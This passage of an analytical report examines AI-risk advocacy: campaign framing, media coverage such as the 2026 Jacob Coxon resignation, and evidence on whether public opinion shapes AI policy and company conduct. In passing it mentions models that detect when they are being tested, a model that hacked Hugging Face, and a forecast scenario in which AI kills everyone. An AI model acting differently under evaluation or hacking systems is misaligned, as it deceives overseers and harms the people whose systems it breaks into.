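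Irreplaceable passes that test fairly well. Its founders came from the climate, civil rights and labour movements, so they presumably care about jobs and bills themselves and aren't just using them to attract supporters. Irreplaceable also lists preventing existential risks as one of its three public aims, under the heading "A slowdown". The MIT notice didn't mention extinction, but it did state the demand for a pause. A student who later read the walkout page might have been surprised by the quotations, but she would already have known that she was marching for a pause.

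Seismic's approach is easier to accuse of manipulation, because it advises campaigners to begin with everyday harms and then deliberately connect them to broader regulation. The researchers published this advice, but a parent who sees an advertisement about chatbots is unlikely to have read it. Industry lobbyists probably will have read it, and they can quote it as evidence that concern for children is a cover. They would have much less to expose if the campaign stated its other aims on its own website.

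The reader of Mowshowitz who raised the question of the reverse effect also suggested a more direct way to talk to someone with an everyday worry, which is to agree that it matters and explain that halting AI development would help with it too. This is honest only if the policy being proposed would actually help. A halt would probably slow the loss of translators' jobs, but a rule that companies must test their largest models for signs of escape would not save any of those jobs, and a campaigner who wants only that rule should not tell translators that it will.

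## How do AI risk groups get media coverage, and how is it framed?

AI risk groups mostly get coverage by giving journalists something new to report, such as a letter signed by famous people or a forecast of disaster by a specific date. The attention usually fades quickly. Probably the biggest burst of coverage so far followed researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, when he warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within two weeks, part of the press was asking who had helped him.

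### Famous names on a short text

An opinion that researchers have held for ten years becomes news when hundreds of well-known people sign it on the same day. The Future of Life Institute used this approach in March 2023 with its letter calling for a six-month pause. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually added their names.

No company paused, but the letter led to more coverage. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and explained why in his *Time* article. That article helped turn John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, into a campaigner. He told Transformer he had known nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier.

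In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't ask for any specific action, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it, and critics had less to argue with than in a letter with a specific demand. Any newspaper could print the whole text, which avoided much of the fidelity problem, the tendency of ideas to get distorted as they spread. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes the statement as the most successful attempt up to late 2025 at getting public and media attention for AI risk.

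In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Such an unusual group helps attract coverage, but the stories can then focus on the celebrities rather than the proposed ban.

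### A book, a forecast and a film

The press can cover a book's argument several times, through reviews, interviews and talks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. The title summarizes the argument, so even a hostile review repeats it. Seismic's researchers suspect that such a stark title also makes people dismiss the message.

Nate Soares was still promoting the book six months later. In February 2026, he and Yudkowsky also met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer. We can't tell whether the book led to the meeting, but a bestseller is easy to give to a politician, so publicity can also help efforts to influence politicians directly.

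*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how AI systems might take over AI research month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In one ending, the companies keep racing and the AI kills everyone; in the other, they slow down and people stay in charge. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* says the scenario won only short-term media attention. But forecasts with dates can return to the news whenever a new model appears, since journalists can check whether events are on schedule. Kokotajlo was a guest on Joe Rogan's podcast 17 months after the scenario was published. The dates also create the danger that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described in 2023, because a wrong forecast is an equally good story for journalists.

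Films reach people who would not read either of these. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and in American cinemas that March. Co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks researchers and company heads what sort of world his child will live in. The film makes the danger personal and still covers extinction, which is close to what Seismic recommends. But it also gives a lot of time to people who expect AI to do great good. A campaign group that wants a film with a large audience has to accept that the director will choose the message.

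### Training people to make videos

Funders can get more control by training or paying video creators. Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who want to discuss AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He told Transformer that the catastrophic risks aren't hard to grasp and that he could explain them to his parents. He thinks specialists make the subject unintelligible because they treat talking to ordinary people as an inconvenience.

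The fellowship's results are hard to measure by views alone. One fellow, Michaël Trazzi, also organised the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026, which was small but gave reporters something to photograph.

80,000 Hours' channel *AI in Context* turned the scenario *AI 2027* into a film that millions of people have watched on YouTube, probably many more than have read the original. This suggests a division of labour in which researchers write a detailed text and video makers bring it to a wider audience.

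People who are good at getting attention may also say things that an organisation can't defend. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words, and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk. The Center had published a one-sentence statement worded carefully enough for the heads of rival companies to sign, and an employee's podcast remarks could undo some of that care.

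### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

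That is probably an overstatement, because X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with Coxon for Axios, reports that the count had passed 115 million by the next afternoon. Four days later it was 169 million. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), calculates that this was 28 times as many views as Jan Leike had when he resigned from OpenAI, which implies about six million for Leike. Yet Leike had been one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment research, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months.

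Coxon's seniority therefore can't explain the difference. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that earlier warnings came before the public was ready to respond. Over the summer, OpenAI's model had hacked Hugging Face and AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and as a result many more people had started to think they should care. If Lambert is right, similar warnings can fail for years before one suddenly spreads, which makes it hard for a funder to judge a campaign by its first few attempts or to repeat a success.

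Coxon's colleagues also kept the story in the news. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In the same exchange, he gave the estimate of the chance of extinction that Irreplaceable later quoted to publicise its walkout. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he also published a plan to keep building. Reporters can present a warning as one person's word against another's when the company denies it, but Anthropic's response left them little to dispute except what should happen next.

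Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and told Mills that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, but calling both companies reckless while they prepared to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to raise the value of either.

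Coxon's warning was mainly a forecast. Mills reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would do so later if it had to race. He did describe some things he had seen, such as models that detect when people are testing them, but he said researchers now deal with that every day. Fortune wrote in its headline that he quit "in alarm at what he saw", and Axios called him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. Anyone who read only the headlines could easily have thought he had uncovered a scandal.

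### Who helped him

According to Lambert, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, as people with something to announce often do. Lambert also suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the posts, but offers no evidence for it. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert thinks the events were opportunistic, even though they looked like a well-run media campaign, because nobody involved seems to have expected so much attention.

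On September 24, the news site Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Forum user SmokingJoe (2026) copied the site's post in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. One source also said DEY. had booked Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had previously said he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

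When DEY. got involved matters more than its involvement itself. A person who suddenly gets hundreds of interview requests has good reason to accept help with them, and Coxon's earlier denial could have been true when he made it. If DEY. was helping before he posted, the denial was misleading. The claim about Soares suggests that the firm knew beforehand, but it comes from one anonymous source and doesn't show what Coxon knew.

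Others looked for an explanation in Coxon's past. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has long wanted to build human-level AI and rejects most warnings about extinction. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, and received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures the following year. The scholarship claim comes from another organisation's reading of Good Ventures' filings, and Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip".

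If Goertzel is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he trained a large model. That would weaken the story of an ordinary programmer shocked by his work, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. People who fear AI often take jobs at AI companies to make them safer, as EA career advisers have encouraged. It is unsurprising that some leave disappointed.

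The dispute still harms campaigners because of the astroturfing problem that Anton Leicht described. Accepting help from a publicist is ordinary, and few people would have objected if Coxon had announced it on the first day. But an apparent attempt to hide it gives opponents a reason to dismiss both Coxon and the people who repeated his warning. Groups that help someone go public should therefore agree in advance on what everyone will say about that help.

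### From the danger to the messenger

In the first two days, Fortune, Axios and The Next Web all led with Coxon's warning. On September 16 the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative paper, reported that the investor David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The following week the conservative site RedState ran *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith (2026)). These two stories are about Coxon's motives and friends, so a person could read them without learning why he thought AI was dangerous.

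A handful of articles can't show how the press as a whole behaved, and these outlets have different politics. In October the speaker of New York's city council still invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI alongside company representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But the change of subject fits what Scheufele and Tewksbury say about framing, since someone who thinks of the resignation as a political operation will judge it by who gains from it.

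Campaigners have even less control over how others depict their events. At the March protest in San Francisco, the signs were mostly about superintelligence and computer chips. Transformer found AI-generated coverage that showed a dense crowd and a woman shouting in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. More people probably worry about jobs than about the topics on the real signs, but the picture misrepresented the protest's message.

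Lambert also objects to the focus on complete extinction, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. He would rather debate cyberattacks on vital infrastructure and AI-assisted biological attacks. He thinks the most extreme view spread because "fear sells". If so, shock value may be both why the media choose extinction and why Seismic's respondents rejected it, since people who would never sign a petition about a shocking claim may still click on it.

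### What large samples of news contain

Researchers can check such impressions by sorting thousands of articles by subject and tone. Lu Xian and colleagues did this in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), with 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. They used software to group articles with similar vocabulary, then interpreted the groups themselves. The main subjects were business, companies' technical progress, regulation and security, and education. A second program rated the tone of each article.

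Overall, coverage was neutral to positive. Business stories were the most favourable, while those on regulation and security were neutral to negative. So even in the year of the open letters, people following the news about generative AI would have read a lot about its economic promise. Warnings competed for coverage with product launches, which companies can hold as often as they like.

These categories are too broad to show how often articles discussed extinction. An article about regulation and security could be about superintelligence, stolen data or both. Many articles also combine several frames. The Associated Press report on Coxon, for example, covers human extinction, hacking, the companies' plans to sell shares, and the race with China. Giving each article one label would leave out three of these frames, so a useful study would need to count every frame and note which one comes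 first.

### Short bursts and lasting coverage

Xian and colleagues found that articles came in bursts around major AI developments and policy discussions. Product launches, summits and open letters fell close together in 2023, so the bursts alone can't show how much of the coverage advocates caused.

A burst can also add many articles without changing what newspapers normally cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that the press runs 10 articles a week on extinction from AI. A letter adds 90 in the first week, and the extra coverage then halves every week. That comes to about 180 extra articles (90 + 45 + 22.5 and so on), nearly all of them within two months. If a newspaper instead hired a reporter who wrote five more articles every week, the reporter would need 36 weeks to add as many, but the articles would keep coming. Agenda-setting depends on repetition, so the reporter may do more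 to make AI salient even before reaching 180 articles.

About two-thirds of the views the Coxon posts had by September 13 came in the first day. News coverage of him lasted longer, helped by Anthropic's replies and the dispute over his publicist. Even so, polls found almost the same opinion on the speed of AI development in late September as in February. The two polls came from different organisations and mostly reflect settled views, but they should have shown a large, lasting change in opinion if there had been one.

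A burst of coverage may matter more to people already paying attention. Sanders replied to Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Goertzel reports that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Publicity had produced another campaigner, as Yudkowsky's article did with Sherman.

### An experiment with real newspapers

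The effects of news coverage are hard to measure because newspapers write about what people are already discussing. To address this problem, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish some of their articles at randomly chosen times, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2017.

In each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same broad policy area, such as immigration or jobs. The outlets wrote the articles on subjects the researchers had approved. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject, and randomly chose one for publication and the other as a comparison. Because the choice was random, any consistent difference in public discussion between the two weeks across the 35 trials must have come from the articles.

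Publication increased the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by about 13,000 over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. That averages about 9% more posts per day than normal. Opinion in the posts also moved about two percentage points towards the position the articles took.

This is a large effect for about three small outlets, and it suggests a funder could achieve a lot by helping several of them cover the same subject at once. But people can post about an issue without ranking it above healthcare, and the researchers didn't measure votes. They also deliberately avoided busy news weeks. Three articles on AI might start a conversation in a quiet week but make no difference in the week after Coxon resigned. AI now makes news almost every day, so the quiet weeks the experiment relied on have become rare.

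### Paying for reporters

Funders can also pay for journalists to cover AI whether or not anything dramatic happens. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit whose donors include Coefficient Giving, runs the best-known programme. It teaches early-career reporters how AI works, then pays them while they work for up to a year at newsrooms such as *Time* and NBC News. The newsrooms assign and edit the stories, and Tarbell promises that its donors have no say in them. Tarbell also publishes Transformer.

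The *New York Post* criticised the programme in May 2026, and AI companies have also objected to it. In September the *Washington Examiner* covered it in an investigation of groups that warn about AI. Crozier (2026) argues in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the groups' backers are too close to Anthropic for the groups to count as independent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes efforts to publicise AI risks as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

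The programme has a conflict of interest because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the programme's reporters may write about Anthropic or its competitors. Readers should be able to see this next to the article. But having donors friendly to Anthropic doesn't guarantee the company good publicity. Critics accuse the same circle of promoting Coxon, who called Anthropic irresponsible.

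The critics also have financial interests. News Corp, which owns the *New York Post*, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. That doesn't make the *Post*'s criticism wrong, any more than Tarbell's donors make its reporters wrong, but few large news organisations can write about AI companies without some financial connection to the subject.

Tarbell's promise of editorial independence addresses only part of the objection, because a donor can make AI more salient without influencing what any story says. If a newsroom has four technology reporters and a donor pays for a fifth to cover AI, readers will see more about AI than they otherwise would, even if the editors make every decision about the new reporter's stories. In the *Science* experiment, the outlets also wrote their own articles, and the choice of subject and date was enough to change what people discussed.

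Philanthropists also fund coverage of other subjects. The Gates Foundation, for example, has long paid for reporting on global development in the *Guardian*. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether the subject deserves more coverage, and AI companies and safety groups disagree about whether AI risk does. It is easier to check whether the articles are fair. Researchers could remove the bylines from stories by Tarbell's fellows and by their colleagues on the same beat, then ask people with different views on AI to rate the stories for accuracy and balance.

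## Does public opinion change AI policy or company behaviour?

Public opinion has changed AI policy most clearly where voters could decide directly, as they did on data centres in November 2026. Its effect on rules for the most powerful models is harder to find. Officials, legislators and AI companies settled most of those rules while few voters were paying attention, and other factors usually explain much of the result.

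### What research on other issues predicts

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed statistical studies, mostly American, and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The effect was stronger on salient issues. Politicians lose very little by ignoring public opinion on issues that voters will have forgotten by election day. Burstein's average probably overstates the effect on obscure issues, because researchers can only study opinions that pollsters have measured, and pollsters mostly ask about already prominent issues.

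*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because voters ignored the subject and politicians relied on the managers' expertise. Managers had much less control over executive pay, which made people angry.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Their model was roughly

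Chance of adoption = a + b₁ × (support among people on middle incomes) + b₂ × (support among the affluent) + b₃ × (support among interest groups)

Gilens and Page (2014) estimated how strongly the preferences of different groups predict US policy. On a common scale, the estimates were 0.03 for middle-income citizens, 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for organised interest groups. So if you already know what affluent people and organised groups want, knowing what middle-income people want barely helps you predict whether a policy will be adopted.

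Critics think Gilens and Page's model can't support that conclusion. Middle- and high-income people agree so often that it is hard to separate their influence, and Omar Bashir's 2015 simulations showed that the method can miss influence that ordinary citizens do have. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%. Gilens and Page can still answer that middle-income people don't necessarily have influence when they get a policy the rich also want.

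They also found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time, as the American system makes it much easier to block a policy than to pass one. This finding is less disputed and more useful to campaigners.

Most Americans want AI regulated but few rank it as a priority, so Burstein's review suggests that their support should have only a small effect on policy until they care more about the issue. Culpepper's work suggests that the industry will do best on technical rules drafted in committee and worst in disputes that the public can easily follow. Gilens and Page's results are a reason to look at donors and organised groups, which are split on AI, with some of the industry's own money going to the side that supports regulation. This split should favour whichever side only needs to block a policy change.

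### The vote to keep state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Leicht attributes the result to popular opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht considers its contribution tiny compared with Bannon's.

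The final vote count makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats opposed the moratorium, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it. Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, and backed out only the day before the vote. After that, senators had nothing to gain by defending a measure that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

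Many organised groups also opposed it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and they had their own powers to protect. Tennessee's musicians stood to lose a 2024 state law against AI imitations of their voices. Part of the industry was opposed too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei recalling that he publicly fought the attempt.

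Public opinion may have mattered most to Blackburn herself, who announced a run for governor five weeks later. If so, it influenced the outcome by frightening one well-placed senator. A campaign can't count on finding another vote that close where it only has to block a proposal. The result also wasn't final, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't require Senate approval.

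### A veto and a signature in California

Two California bills offer a nearly controlled comparison. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, even though the AI Policy Institute's polls had found majority support for it. Exactly a year later, he signed its successor, SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed enough in that year to explain the reversal.

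The bill had changed much more. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that models costing over $100 million to train did not cause a catastrophe, and would have let the state sue them. SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Between the two bills, a group of experts Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

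New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another safety law for the largest developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Plausibly, public opinion helped decide whether there would be a law, and organised groups decided how strict it would be. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), a study by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips of 39 policies across the 50 states, is compatible with this. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on salient issues. However, Newsom might have signed a mild bill that Anthropic liked even if voters had been indifferent, and two bills are too few to rule that out.

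The risk for campaigners is that a governor can satisfy a general wish for regulation by signing the weaker of two bills. Few voters could have said how SB 53 differed from SB 1047, so few would have punished the governor for choosing SB 53.

### Data centres on the ballot

The local votes of November 2026 are the strongest evidence that public opinion can change policy, because voters decided the results directly rather than through a legislature. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that more than 30 localities in nine states voted for moratoriums, bans or other restrictions. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on big computing companies that want tax breaks.

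The 40 wins in 41 contests can't be generalised to all American towns, because residents usually get a measure onto the ballot where they are already angry, often about a particular building site. Data centres are also unusually easy to vote against, since the burdens fall on their neighbours while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Still, the results are what Culpepper's account predicts. The industry has far more money and expertise than a residents' group, but neither helps much once everyone in town has an opinion.

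Politicians noticed the public's anger. Semafor's report cites an analysis that found Democrats running anti-tech or anti-data-centre advertisements in more than 130 races for Congress or governor. Hardly any voters gave AI as the reason for their vote, but electricity bills did decide votes, and a candidate can use a data centre to talk about bills. Opinion influenced policy here because it was attached to something local and visible, which rules on how companies test their models are not.

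### The executive order of June 2026

Voters had much less influence on the federal government's largest step in 2026. In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

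Most voters would have approved of an order like this, but there is little sign that they caused it. Segerie attributes it to alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which fits the order's narrow scope. Around election day, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government trying to please voters would presumably have advertised what it had done.

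The episode counts against a prediction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which said in late 2025 that policy would follow the industry's wishes unless the public mobilised on a large scale. The paper cited research by the political scientist Jason Barabas for the view that elites and institutions decide matters the public isn't watching. The research may well be right and the prediction wrong, because elites do not always want what the industry wants, and in June they were frightened of hackers.

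### What the election money bought

The AI industry has tried to influence lawmakers by spending on their elections. Most of this money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two networks.

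| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised by summer 2026 | $75–140 million | $80 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

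Sources give different totals for Leading the Future. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put it at more than $75 million in June, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) called it a $140 million network in August. Public First's figure is the organisers' own, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and includes $20 million that Anthropic gave to the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this gift on elections. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because a gift for other work frees other donors' money for campaigning.

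Bores, a New York assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which is why Leading the Future made him its main target when he ran for Congress. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary in June, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores lost, even though his side outspent the industry by almost two to one.

Neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Still, the spending may deter state legislators from writing safety bills, because they now know that a bill could bring an $8 million campaign against them and that Public First might not defend them.

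In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the super PAC networks had realised how much the public disliked AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The groups may also have chosen safe seats for more ordinary reasons, since backing candidates who are sure to win is a common way to earn lawmakers' gratitude and makes a group's record look better.

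The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92%, but races that were never in doubt raised that figure. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 of those races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, written the day after the vote, White counted nine losses for crypto and AI groups in the 12 competitive races called by then. Most of the money they lost was crypto money, so those figures are weak evidence about AI.

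The most Leading the Future spent on a candidate in a competitive race was $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, notes that Democrats won with promises to rein in AI companies. The industry insiders in Landymore (2026), *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, deny that the results were a verdict on them.

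The insiders have a point about the candidates. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), Democrats took both chambers, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen in the House. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been punishing the AI industry in particular, the Republicans Public First backed should have done clearly better than those Leading the Future backed. A swing against the president's party explains both sets of losses, but it can't explain the votes on the data-centre measures, which had no party label.

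### Lobbying legislators directly

ControlAI, the British group that pays YouTubers to cover AI risk, also asks individual legislators for meetings. Its staff explain the danger of extinction and invite each legislator to sign a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This combines private lobbying with public commitments that anyone can count.

Leticia García Martínez describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Very few were up to date on AI. The *Guardian* reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the campaign by December 2025. Britain has about 1,500 MPs and peers, so that would be roughly 7% of them even if all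 the supporters were MPs or peers.

A hundred signatures in about a year is fast for a small organisation, and it supports Segerie's claim that many politicians have never had the conversation. It is much weaker evidence of influence on policy. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email, and a backbencher risks little by signing. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so ControlAI was asking the government to keep that promise. There was still no bill when the hundredth parliamentarian signed.

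ControlAI has since taken its campaign to Canada. The country's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the campaign had no similar promise to enforce.

Segerie reports that 40 members of the US Congress, also about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. This is the nearest US equivalent to ControlAI's list. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he places most of them on the two lowest levels of his belief funnel, where nobody is yet pushing for specific measures.

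The number can't have doubled every five and a half months throughout, as he suggests, because five members in early 2023 would then have become more than the entire Congress by mid-2026. Growth from five to 40 is three doublings, which took about 13 months each. The faster rate may describe recent growth. The difference matters for planning a campaign, because half of Congress would have spoken about the subject by autumn 2027 at the faster rate, but not until mid-2029 at the slower one.

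Neither projection accounts for elections. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, some of the 40 will have left and dozens of new members will arrive, many of them after campaigning against data centres. These new members may talk about AI often without mentioning loss of control.

### Whether companies slowed down because of the public

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on how fast AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI systems improve themselves and control the pace of the most advanced development as a whole. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. According to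 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the leading companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

The timing of the statements suggests public pressure, but only weakly, because hardly any month of 2026 passed without alarming news about AI and almost any announcement would have followed some burst of publicity. The statements came less than three months after Jacob Coxon's resignation and four weeks after the midterms. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's essay as the second part of one from September, the month Coxon resigned.

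Amodei gives other reasons for the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against the theft of its model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The training run was due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided to delay it before anyone voted.

Anthropic also faced other pressures. It was preparing to sell shares, employees of the leading AI companies had published an open letter, and the new Democratic majorities made a federal law more likely. A company that expects regulation has reason to propose its own version first. Voters could therefore have contributed by electing those majorities, even if Amodei never considered public opinion. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and people inside the companies have an interest in describing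 their choices as principled.

Amodei describes one way that outsiders influence AI companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If Amodei is right, the opinions that matter most to an AI company are those of a few thousand engineers, who are far easier to reach than the electorate and can punish a company immediately by working elsewhere.

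OpenAI's statement also required less sacrifice than Anthropic's. OpenAI's limits would bind it only if its competitors agreed to them, so it gave up almost nothing by proposing them. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on safety looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still postpone dangerous capabilities very little, because competitors keep training and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue. The forecast covers only the training delay. One of StanislavKrym's readers pointed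 out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which could matter more.

A company acting alone can therefore give up a lot and have little effect on when the danger arrives. Six weeks would matter much more if a law imposed them on every company at once, as Amodei's pacing principle might, but Congress would have to pass that law.

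## Do protests and radical groups help or harm the cause?

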